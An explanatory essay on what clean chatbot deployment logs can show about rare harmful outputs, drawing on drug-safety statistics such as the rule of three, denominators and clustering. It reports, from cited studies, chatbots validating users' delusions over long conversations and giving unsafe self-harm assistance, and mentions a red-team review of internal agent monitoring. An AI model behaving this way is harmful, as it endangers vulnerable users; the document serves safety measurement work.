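# What clean deployment logs can and cannot tell us about rare harmful chatbot outputs

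## How drug safety looks for rare harms, and what a chatbot log offers

Companies that run chatbots usually keep a log of what users wrote and what the chatbot answered. Reviewers search these logs for harmful outputs, such as a reply that encourages a user in crisis to self-harm. An output that meets a written definition of the harm under study is a harmful event. A clean log is a log of real use in which reviewers have found no harmful events. The people who run, buy or regulate the chatbot then have to decide how much weight to give a clean log as evidence.

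Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000,000 messages, 20 from each of 50,000 users. A grader, meaning the person or model that decides whether an exchange contains the harmful event, has read every exchange and found nothing. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the event, a log of this size would still contain no events more than one time in three. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million messages a day would produce the event about 100 times a day. The log is therefore compatible with a rate that some operators would find alarming, though it does exclude much higher ones.

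Drug regulators have worked on the same problem for decades. A serious reaction may never appear in a medicine's trials but still injure people once millions take it. Regulators' methods for finding such reactions and estimating how common they might be largely apply to chatbots too.

### Why trials miss rare reactions

European drug labels sort side effects by frequency. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information, a "very common" side effect affects at least 1 patient in 10, and a "common" one affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. An "uncommon" side effect affects from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, a "rare" one from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and a "very rare" one fewer than 1 in 10,000.

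Trials are too small to detect the rarest harms on that scale. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) looked at 498 new medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023 and counted how many people had received each one before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines (those that treat rare diseases) and 9,772 for vaccines. For about half of the 498, fewer than 1,000 people had received the medicine before approval. The yearly median also fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years since 2017, as more of the new drugs targeted rare diseases or narrow groups of patients.

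Regulators accept this openly. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and manufacturers together to agree on common standards. Its *Population Exposure* (1995) covers long-term drugs for conditions that do not threaten life. Under this guideline, a company can expect to test a drug on about 1,500 people in total. Regulators do not expect these trials to characterise reactions that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The evidence on long-term use is even more limited. If 100 patients take the drug for a year and none has a serious reaction, regulators can be reasonably sure only that the yearly rate is no higher than 3%.

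A trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, explains this with a shortcut known as the rule of three. A 1-in-10,000 reaction requires 30,000 patients, and a programme of the median size, 1,787 people, has about one chance in six of including a case. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, point out that a 1-in-1,000 reaction still means 20,000 people harmed if 20 million patients take the drug.

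A patient who falls ill while taking a drug may have fallen ill for another reason. Drug safety researchers therefore distinguish an adverse event, which is any medical problem that occurs during treatment, from an adverse reaction, for which there is reasonable evidence that the drug was responsible. Proving that a drug causes a reaction takes far more patients than observing a first case. Beasley and Tamura consider an easy case, in which a reaction affects 1 in 1,000 people on the drug and nobody on placebo. Even then, a trial needs 7,905 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

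Trials can also miss a harm because patients use the drug too briefly. Picato, a skin gel that the EU approved in 2012, left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer. Its developers had tested it on 1,165 people, but the longest exposure on record was three days, which was too short to reveal a slow-developing cancer in any number of patients. Picato was the only one of the 498 medicines in the count by Bouwman and colleagues to be withdrawn for a stated safety reason. That is somewhat reassuring, but many reactions discovered after approval lead to a new warning on the label while the drug stays on sale.

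### Trials, reports and health records

A rate has a numerator, the number of events, and a denominator, the number of people or occasions that could have produced an event. Drug safety has three main sources of evidence, and they differ in which of these two numbers they provide.

In a drug trial, the investigators know who took the drug, and they follow each person and record what happens. But Onakpoya notes that published trial reports sometimes omit adverse events that the investigators collected, when their frequency is below 2% or even below 5%.

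After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and manufacturers can choose to report suspected harms, in what are called spontaneous reports. The FDA, the US drug regulator, collects them in its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which took over its predecessor's data in March 2026. Reports can come from the whole population of users, including groups that trials leave out, and a handful can amount to a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. The FDA warns that the system contains duplicates and incomplete reports, that nobody has verified their contents, and that a report does not establish that the product caused the event. According to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, many events are never reported (underreporting), and the share that is reported can change with publicity and with a product's time on the market. The reports therefore cannot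 give a rate of harm, because they miss an unknown number of events and do not show how many people took the drug without trouble.

The European Commission forbids drug companies to choose a side effect's frequency class from reporting rates. A company that learns of a new reaction through reports must check every study that could have detected it. If none of them showed a case, the company must use the highest rate consistent with those studies rather than zero. Companies also may not claim in the label's side-effects section that a specific reaction is absent.

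Active surveillance fills part of the gap. The regulator searches health records that exist for other purposes instead of waiting for someone to report a harm. The FDA's Sentinel System works mainly on insurance claims. Insurers keep their own data, run the analysis code that Sentinel sends them and return only summary results. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), by April 2024 the network held over 1.3 billion person-years of data (a person-year is one person observed for one year), covering more than 371 million patient identifiers.

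Sentinel's claims data provide a denominator because they show who filled a prescription. The numerator, the count of harms, depends on the quality of the billing codes. Claims lack clinical detail, and the FDA has judged the system insufficient for some safety questions. Where the codes are adequate, Sentinel can estimate how often a harm described in a single case report occurs. After one published case of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant on nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to estimate how often this happened in children on such drugs. It then approved new label warnings based on Sentinel's data and other sources.

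Semaglutide, the active substance in Ozempic and Wegovy, shows how these sources work together. The Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* reports that the first Danish reports of NAION, an eye condition that can destroy sight, arrived in the summer of 2024. Two studies of Danish health registers followed, and the agency then pressed for a European review. Denmark had 28 reports by the end of May 2025, too few to show how common the condition was or whether the drug caused it. The answer came mostly from large studies of health records, which pointed to roughly double the usual risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, or about one extra case per 10,000 person-years, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025). Trial data also pointed to a slightly higher risk. EMA recommended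 adding the condition to the label as "very rare".

### What carries over to a chatbot log

Each source has a rough counterpart among the evidence that a chatbot operator can gather.

| Drug safety | Chatbot | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Pre-release tests | Known: testers check every answer | Known, but testers choose the prompts |
| Spontaneous reports | User complaints | Incomplete by an unknown amount | Unknown from drug reports; an operator can count the messages it answered |
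| Active surveillance | Reviewed logs | Known as far as the billing codes or the grader catch the event | Known |

Before a chatbot's release, testers can use prompts designed to provoke the harmful output, whereas no ethical drug trial tries to cause a dangerous reaction. But the failure rate on such prompts is not the rate in ordinary use. Complaints about chatbots have much the same weakness as reports of drug reactions. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compare the monitoring of medical tools built on language models with the monitoring of drugs after approval, and find that relying on voluntary reports by clinicians invites underreporting and delay. An operator who knows how many messages the chatbot answered has an advantage over a regulator who has only drug reports, but still cannot calculate the rate of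 harm by dividing complaints by messages.

The running example is a form of active surveillance, and it is large compared with a drug trial. Its 50,000 users are about 28 times the median number of people who take an ordinary medicine before approval. However, its rates may not be directly comparable with drug rates, which are per patient, because harms in a log are most naturally counted per message. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each message, a user who sends 20 messages has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of encountering it, and that chance grows with every further message.

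In several respects, a chatbot log is better evidence than drug safety data. It records each exchange word for word, while an insurance claim gives only a billing code. A second reviewer can therefore check the first one's grading, and a team that changes its definition of harm can reread the same exchanges. Cause is also much easier to establish. A patient on a new drug might have had a heart attack anyway, which is why trials need placebo groups and thousands of extra patients. The chatbot produced every harmful reply in its log, so there is no background rate to subtract, as long as we are counting outputs and not what users did next.

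The operator can also replay an exchange by sending the same conversation to the model again, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a patient's first dose. Ong and colleagues observe that a language model can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Replaying a conversation a thousand times might therefore produce a harmful reply even if the original reply was harmless.

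Experience with a drug accumulates because a tablet sold this year contains the same active substance as one sold five years ago, whereas a developer may replace or adjust the model behind a chatbot within weeks. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn hospitals that a vendor can update a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without the hospital's knowledge. A small adjustment does not necessarily mean a small change in risk, as Ong and colleagues point out about new versions built on the same underlying model. If the million messages in the running example came from four successive versions, the clean log describes the four combined, and the version now in service may have answered only a fraction of the messages.

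Users also differ from patients. People who take a blood-pressure tablet aren't trying to cause liver failure, but some users work hard to get a chatbot to produce the output its developer wants to prevent. They try new wordings and share the ones that succeed. The rate of harmful events therefore depends on who is using the chatbot and what they have learned, and it can jump without any change to the model. Even among well-meaning users, Kellogg and colleagues expect a language model to behave differently from one population to another in ways that are hard to predict, so a clean log from office workers is weak evidence about how the model will behave with teenagers.

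Each user's exposure in the running example is short, like Picato's three days. With 20 messages from each user, the log contains little evidence about what happens to somebody who talks to the chatbot every evening for a year. If the harmful event tends to appear late in long conversations, adding another 50,000 light users will hardly help us find it.

Finally, a chatbot log does not record the injury. Drug safety starts from an injured patient and works back towards a cause, whereas a log contains the cause and ends when the user closes the window. Ong and colleagues describe this problem with AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into clinical notes. If nobody corrects a detail the scribe invented, it can pass into later notes, where readers can't tell where it came from. A patient might come to harm from it months afterwards, in another clinic, and the scribe's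 log would not show it. A clean log can put an upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs, but estimating how many people those outputs injure requires records from elsewhere.

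## Defining the harmful event and counting the chances for it

Before reviewers can report that a log contains no harmful events, they have to decide which outputs count as harmful and which interactions gave the chatbot a chance to produce one. These decisions can matter more than the size of the log. In the running example, the upper bound on the event rate (the highest rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence) can be 3 in a million or several per cent, depending on what reviewers decide.

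### Writing a definition that a second grader can apply

Vaccine researchers faced this problem with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that occasionally follows vaccination. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient with a rash and a cough had anaphylaxis, so the Brighton Collaboration publishes standard case definitions to help researchers in different countries count the same thing. *The Prevalence of Immediate Hypersensitivity Reactions to the BNT162b2 mRNA Vaccine* sets out its definition of anaphylaxis. The reaction must begin suddenly, progress rapidly and involve at least two organ systems. Widespread hives and swelling of the upper airway are major criteria, while itchy red eyes and a persistent dry cough are minor ones. A level 1 case, the most certain kind, needs a major skin criterion and a major respiratory or cardiovascular one. Weaker combinations have lower levels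 of certainty, and level 5 means "not a case", according to *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings*.

The count depends heavily on which levels of the Brighton definition researchers include. *Patients with suspected allergic reactions to COVID‐19 vaccines can be safely revaccinated* covers 199,377 vaccinations in one Danish region. Nine reactions met the definition, or 45 per million vaccinations, but only one was an evident level 1 case, or about 5 per million. The review *Anaphylactic and nonanaphylactic reactions to SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* lists early US data with 19 cases in 7.6 million doses, or 2.5 per million. Ten of the 19 were level 1, so counting only those would cut the rate by about half. The rate in another US study was 247 per million, and the Danish researchers could not explain why the published rates differ so much.

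For the running example, a team interested in replies that encourage self-harm might write the following definition.

- An opportunity is a user message which, read together with the conversation so far, states or clearly implies that the user is thinking about suicide or self-injury. A question for a novel or an essay does not count unless the user also mentions such thoughts of their own.
- A harmful event is a reply to such a message that approves of the idea, gives or improves a method, or advises the user to hide it from other people.
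- A reply that merely fails to mention a crisis line is not a harmful event. Graders record it separately.
- For every harmful event, the grader notes which user message created the opportunity and which words in the reply met the definition.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots on adolescents' mental health conversations, uses a similar rule for evidence. Its automated grader must cite the messages that make a criterion apply and the replies that justify the score. Its instructions also require the grader to record a failure if the chatbot had to do something and never replied.

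No definition anticipates every case, so a team also needs a way to settle disputes. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters sorted messages to mental health chatbots into seven categories, such as suicidal ideation, substance abuse and no crisis. They agreed beforehand to use the more experienced rater's label wherever they differed. The researchers also recalculated their results with the other rater's labels. The raters decided that a number still counts when someone quotes it only to argue against a target, and recorded that decision as open to revision.

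Graders disagree even when they have written criteria. Three clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* reached an agreement score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They differed largely over whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all, and therefore over what counted as an opportunity for the harmful event. The six experts in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) accepted most of its definitions. But only four accepted the definition of "Early Signs" of risk, where ordinary distress starts to become something more dangerous, and only four accepted that of "substituting professional care".

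Agreement was higher in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations with a shared rubric reached a reliability of 0.77. Agreement can also vary widely within one project. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.45 between human graders and 0.08 between the human majority and the model that graded the same material.

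If two qualified graders would disagree about many of the difficult replies, one may find a harmful reply in a log that the other considers clean. A team can check this by giving both graders the replies closest to counting as harmful and reporting whether each grader still considers the log clean.

Changing the threshold for harm can change a chatbot's numbers as much as it changes a vaccine's. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One scale measured the potential to distort a user's view of reality. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild on this scale, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. They rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about 1,100 in the sample. According to Anthropic, between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations were mild on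 each of the study's three scales, or more than 20,000 per scale. A team that counted mild cases as harmful would report a rate about 20 times as high from the same log.

A narrow definition makes a clean log easier to obtain and less informative. If only explicit encouragement counts as harmful, a log with no harmful events may still contain many replies that went along with a user's plan. A log that is clean under a broad definition is also clean under every narrower definition within it.

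Reviewers should fix the wording of the definition before they start grading, or they may be tempted to adjust it when they find an embarrassing reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of 20 kinds of chatbot misbehaviour, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed each grader's instructions before estimating how often a new model would misbehave. They used the same instructions to check the estimates after the model's release.

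### Messages, conversations, users and user-weeks

A team must also choose a denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates as shares of both users and messages.

| Possible signs in what users write | Weekly active users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
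| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the state of users. They estimate the opportunities for a bad answer, not how often ChatGPT gave one. Sharma and colleagues mention that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week.

The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do. A person who shows such signs in one message may also ask about recipes or homework that week, and those messages add to the total. The two suicide figures cannot be compared this way, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation.

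OpenAI's user figures are weekly, so their unit is the user-week, or one user active in one week. A weekly share is not enough to work out how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If every user instead had an independent 0.15% chance each week, about 7.5% of those active every week of the year would show such signs at least once.

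With no events in n independent trials, the upper bound is about 3/n, so the running example gives a different bound for each denominator. For illustration, the table assumes that each conversation has five messages and each user was active in two different weeks.

| Denominator | Number in the log | Upper bound with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 3 per million messages |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 15 per million conversations |
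| User-weeks | 100,000 | 30 per million user-weeks |
| Users | 50,000 | 60 per million users |

The evidence is the same in every row. An operator who wants to quote a small number will prefer to count messages, so a reader should check the unit before comparing two chatbots.

The right unit to count depends on how the harm happens. A single reply with instructions for a suicide method can do harm by itself, so it makes sense to count replies. Williams and colleagues do this. Their graders label only the last reply in each sampled conversation, and they report rates per 100,000 replies. Other harms build up gradually. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude validated a user's belief in a conspiracy against them over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. A grader who read those replies one at a time might see most of them as ordinary sympathy and not flag them. For such harms, reviewers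 need to grade whole conversations and report rates per conversation.

Counting by user makes the most sense when someone wants to know their own risk, or a parent wants to know a child's. But that risk grows with use, so the bound of 60 per million users applies only to people who send 20 messages.

### Why opportunities matter more than volume

Most messages to a chatbot give it no realistic chance to encourage self-harm. A helpful answer about a spreadsheet formula, for example, is almost no evidence of how the chatbot would respond to someone in despair.

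If OpenAI's 0.05% held in the running example, about 500 of the 1,000,000 messages would contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If the chatbot answered all 500 without a harmful event, the upper bound on its failure rate for such messages would be about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. That is 2,000 times the bound of 3 in a million, which is correct for all messages together but is the wrong number for users in crisis. For psychosis and mania, 0.01% of messages would leave 100 opportunities and a bound of about 3%.

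The same problem arises with software that reads amounts and account identifiers from documents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates the upper bound on the error rate using only the critical items that the software could have misread, however many pages it processed. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 2,995 critical items without an error. A chatbot operator would need a clean log of about 6 million messages to collect that many with signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

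*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that explicitly includes the opportunity, along with the subject, the risk event and the timeframe. Its example is the number of conversations per year in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal ideation or self-harm, among conversations in which US users seek support for those problems. For the running example, the measure could be how many messages receive a reply that meets the definition of the harmful event, among messages sent during the log period by users who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

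Mengesha and colleagues start from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users and estimate that about 4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that 2.4 million of these went wrong in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share that went wrong therefore fell from about 60% to about 33%, even though the number rose. Counting only the bad conversations would have hidden this fall.

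Their absolute numbers are probably too high, because they assume that bad replies are as common in all conversations about suicide or self-harm as in the "challenging" ones OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the test sets consist of cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The figure from real traffic is lower but not negligible. Williams and colleagues report unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies from the "Thinking" version of GPT-5 between August and November 2025. In the same period, OpenAI's message estimate implied that about 50 of every 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If all the unsafe replies answered such messages, the failure rate per opportunity would be about 11%. This is rough because the two figures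 cover different traffic and some of the unsafe replies may have gone to users who showed no such signs. Even so, the rate per opportunity could plausibly be hundreds of times the rate per reply.

Some other harms can occur almost anywhere in the log. Any factual question can draw an invented answer, so a million ordinary messages include a great many chances for one. The number of chances also depends on the mix of topics. About 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Another million messages from programmers would do little to reduce the uncertainty about conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

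Counting the opportunities for a harmful output is also prone to error. OpenAI warns that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a classifier finds all 500 crisis messages in the running example but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others by mistake. It then returns about 1,500 messages, including 1,000 false alarms. An operator who treats all 1,500 as opportunities will report an upper bound of 0.2%, a third of the correct 0.6%. To avoid this, clinicians can read a random sample of the flagged messages and estimate how many are genuine. If the classifier misses crisis messages, the bound covers only the kinds of crisis it detects, which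 may be the most explicit ones.

### What the log leaves out

A log seldom contains everything a chatbot does. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They excluded Temporary Chats, traffic from OpenAI employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise (the business product), Codex (the coding tool) and the API (which other companies use to build the model into their own products). For technical reasons, they also could not include conversations with file attachments. They state that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

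Some of these gaps are likely to matter for safety. People may prefer a temporary chat for the subjects that reviewers most want to see. A company that uses the API can give the model its own instructions and offer it to different users, such as teenagers on a companion app. OpenAI raises a related concern that people who volunteer their chats for WildChat, a public collection of conversations, may not share the sensitive ones.

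Sharma and colleagues sampled consumer conversations from a single week, and their first filter removed those in which the user showed malicious intent. Privacy rules also limited them to analyzing one conversation at a time, so a user who returned to the same delusion in 30 conversations would appear as 30 unrelated people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports a similar difficulty even with logs from people who came forward about psychological harm, because the logs often omitted part of their history with chatbots.

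Other activity never reaches the log. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer receives none of those conversations. Companies also use their models internally, sometimes as agents that work for hours without a person watching. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, describes a three-week review intended partly to estimate how much of this internal activity OpenAI was monitoring as of July 2026.

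A tight bound on the failure rate can be far too low for the whole service if the log misses even a small part of the traffic. Suppose the log in the running example covers nine-tenths of a chatbot's messages and shows that the failure rate there is below 3 in a million. If the failure rate in the missing tenth is 1 in 1,000, the rate across the whole service is at least 100 in a million. Collecting more messages from the logged part would not reveal this. The operator can only review the missing traffic as well or limit the claim to the traffic that reviewers saw.

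### Messages from the same user

The bounds so far assume that each message is an independent trial, but 20 messages from one user are not independent. The user tends to return to the same subjects in the same style, and within a conversation the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. Sharma and colleagues found that most of their groups of reality-distorting conversations escalated as they went on. Because a chatbot that fails with a particular user may do so several times, 20 clean replies to one user are weaker evidence than 20 clean replies to 20 different people.

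Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the information in a sample. With m messages from each user, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two messages from the same user, the formula is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

We can derive the design effect by scoring each message 1 if it led to a harmful event and 0 if it did not. Let σ² be the variance of one score. If a user's m messages are independent, their total score has variance mσ². If any two of them have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², which brings the variance to mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of messages by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent messages that would carry as much information.

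When events are rare, the correlation is roughly the chance that any other given message from a user also led to a harmful event, given that one did. With a correlation of 0.1, a harmful reply would on average come with about 1.9 others among that user's remaining 19 messages. The design effect is then 2.9, so the 1,000,000 messages in the running example count as about 345,000 independent ones.

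| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 840,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345,000 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95,000 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 50,000 | 60 |

In the last row, either all of a user's messages lead to harmful events or none do. Each user's 19 messages after the first then add no information, so the number of chances is the number of users, 50,000.

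A clean log cannot show which row is correct. Statisticians estimate the correlation by checking whether events are concentrated in a few users or spread evenly over many, which they cannot do without any events. A chatbot that fails at random and one that fails repeatedly with a few users can both produce a million records with no harmful event.

An operator can estimate the correlation from milder, more common bad replies if the same log contains enough of them, but has to assume that the severe kind clusters in the same way. The cautious alternative is to assume full correlation, which raises the bound in the running example from 3 to 60 per million, the highest that any correlation can give. In real logs, some users write far more messages than others. If 500 heavy users had written half of the million messages, that half would count as only 500 independent observations under full correlation.

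The correction also applies to opportunities, which provide less evidence to begin with. Suppose the 500 crisis messages came from 75 users (0.15% of 50,000), or about seven messages each. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective number of messages from 500 to about 320 and raise the upper bound from 0.6% to 0.9%. With full correlation, only the 75 users would count and the bound would be 4%, so a log of a million clean messages would be compatible with a chatbot that fails 1 in 25 users in crisis.

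If reviewers draw messages at random from all traffic, each draw has the same chance of turning up a harmful event, equal to the average rate across the traffic. This is true even though some prompts are far more dangerous than others and a change of wording can shift the risk. Williams and colleagues rely on this when they sample user messages at random and treat each one as a trial with the same probability.

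The bound also holds for a fixed set of messages with unequal risks, as long as the outcomes are independent. If two messages each have a 10% risk, the chance that neither produces an event is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has no risk and the other has a 20% risk, the average is the same but the chance falls to 80%. For a given average, unequal risks therefore make a clean log slightly less likely, and a bound that assumes equal risks is slightly too cautious. The bound still applies only to the average risk. In the running example, a failure rate of 1 in 500 in crises and zero elsewhere would average one in a million.

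Random sampling also solves much of the clustering problem. Suppose the service answers 100 million messages a day, 20 from each of 5 million users, and reviewers draw 1,000,000 of them at random. Few users would contribute more than one message. Even if each user's messages were fully correlated, the design effect would be only about 1.19, and the sample would be equivalent to about 840,000 independent messages, compared with 50,000 in the running example. The sample would still contain only about 500 crisis messages, but they would come from nearly 500 different people, so the bound of 0.6% would hold almost regardless of the correlation.

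## Calculating the upper bound from zero events

The bounds of 3 in a million for all messages and 0.6% for crisis messages both come from the rule of three, which statisticians popularised for medical data with no adverse events so far. The rule takes a few lines of algebra to derive, but people often misread the result, and the rule fails if they choose which clean record to report after seeing the data.

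### Deriving the rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one message leads to a harmful event. One message then has a chance of 1 − p of staying clean. If n messages are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

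For the running example, (1 − p)^n also gives the chance of a clean log at different true rates.

| True rate per million messages | Chance that 1,000,000 messages contain no harmful event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

The chance falls smoothly, and nothing special happens at 3. The cut-off at 5% is a convention.

Doctors mostly know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The standard contrast agent injected by radiologists causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the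 known risk of the old one. The clean record therefore does not show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

Surgeons needed the same reminder in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) asked surgeons to remember 3/n when they read such claims or had not yet had a disaster themselves. Eypasch and colleagues recommended the formula for series of more than 30 patients.

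### Exact bounds and other confidence levels

Below about 30 trials, the approximation becomes noticeably too high. Solving the equation without approximating gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. The difference between it and the rule of three matters only for small samples, as Browne showed in a letter about the article by Winkler and colleagues (Browne and Eddings, 2002). The rule of three overstates the exact bound by 7.8% at n = 20 and by just over 2% at n = 80. Browne's letter misprints the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05.

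Recent work on AI evaluation uses the exact bound. *R-BED* (2026), an evaluation framework, lists 29 clean trials as enough to bound a rate below 10% and 299 as enough for 1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tests whether an evaluation method mistakes noise for a real effect. The method made no such mistake on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its rate of such mistakes. This counted as a pass because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety test, has an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that number instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs, but warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula gives only an approximation.

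For other confidence levels, the 3 in 3/n changes to −ln(α), where α is the accepted chance of error.

| Claim | Multiplier | Upper bound in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, one-sided | 3.00 | 3.0 per million |
| 95%, two-sided | 3.69 | 3.7 per million |
| 99%, one-sided | 4.61 | 4.6 per million |
| 99.9%, one-sided | 6.91 | 6.9 per million |
| 95%, jointly for 20 kinds of harm | 5.99 | 6.0 per million |

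The upper bound grows fairly slowly as the required confidence increases. Cutting the chance of error from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, raises the bound by a factor of only 2.3.

A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero events, the lower end is zero and no rate can lie below it, so only the 2.5% at the upper end remains. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* warns users of its statistics program that the "95%" interval then gives 97.5% confidence. Two teams with the same clean log could therefore report bounds of 3.0 and 3.7 per million, both labelled 95%, because one used the rule of three and the other used software that calculates a two-sided interval.

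### Several kinds of harm at once

Operators usually look for more than one kind of harm. Williams and colleagues, for instance, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. If a team calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 20 harms, each bound has its own chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the harms. Each of the 20 bounds then has at most a 0.25% chance of failing, and because −ln(0.0025) is about 6, each bound is about 6/n for n observations. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the general form as ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of categories and α is the total chance of error. In the running example, we can say with 95% confidence that every kind of harm that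 has not appeared has a rate below 6 in a million.

Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the categories that stayed clean makes the bounds fail too often, even though only those categories get a zero-event bound. Suppose all 20 harms have a true rate just above 3 in a million, so that each has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the log. There is a 38% chance that exactly one of them stays clean. A team that corrects for only that one category will then report a bound of 3 in a million for it, which is below the true rate. The method therefore fails at least 38% of the time in this example, although it is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time.

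A team that reports a bound only if all 20 categories are clean can use the ordinary bound of 3 in a million for each category. If any category's true rate were higher, the chance of that category being clean would be below 5%, and the chance of all 20 being clean would be no higher. The team has to commit to this rule before the review, and it has no bound to report if it finds even one harmful output.

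### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A team that applies the exact method to a fresh log will get a bound below the chatbot's true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. The chance that a particular chatbot with a clean log is below its bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common safe and unsafe chatbots were to begin with.

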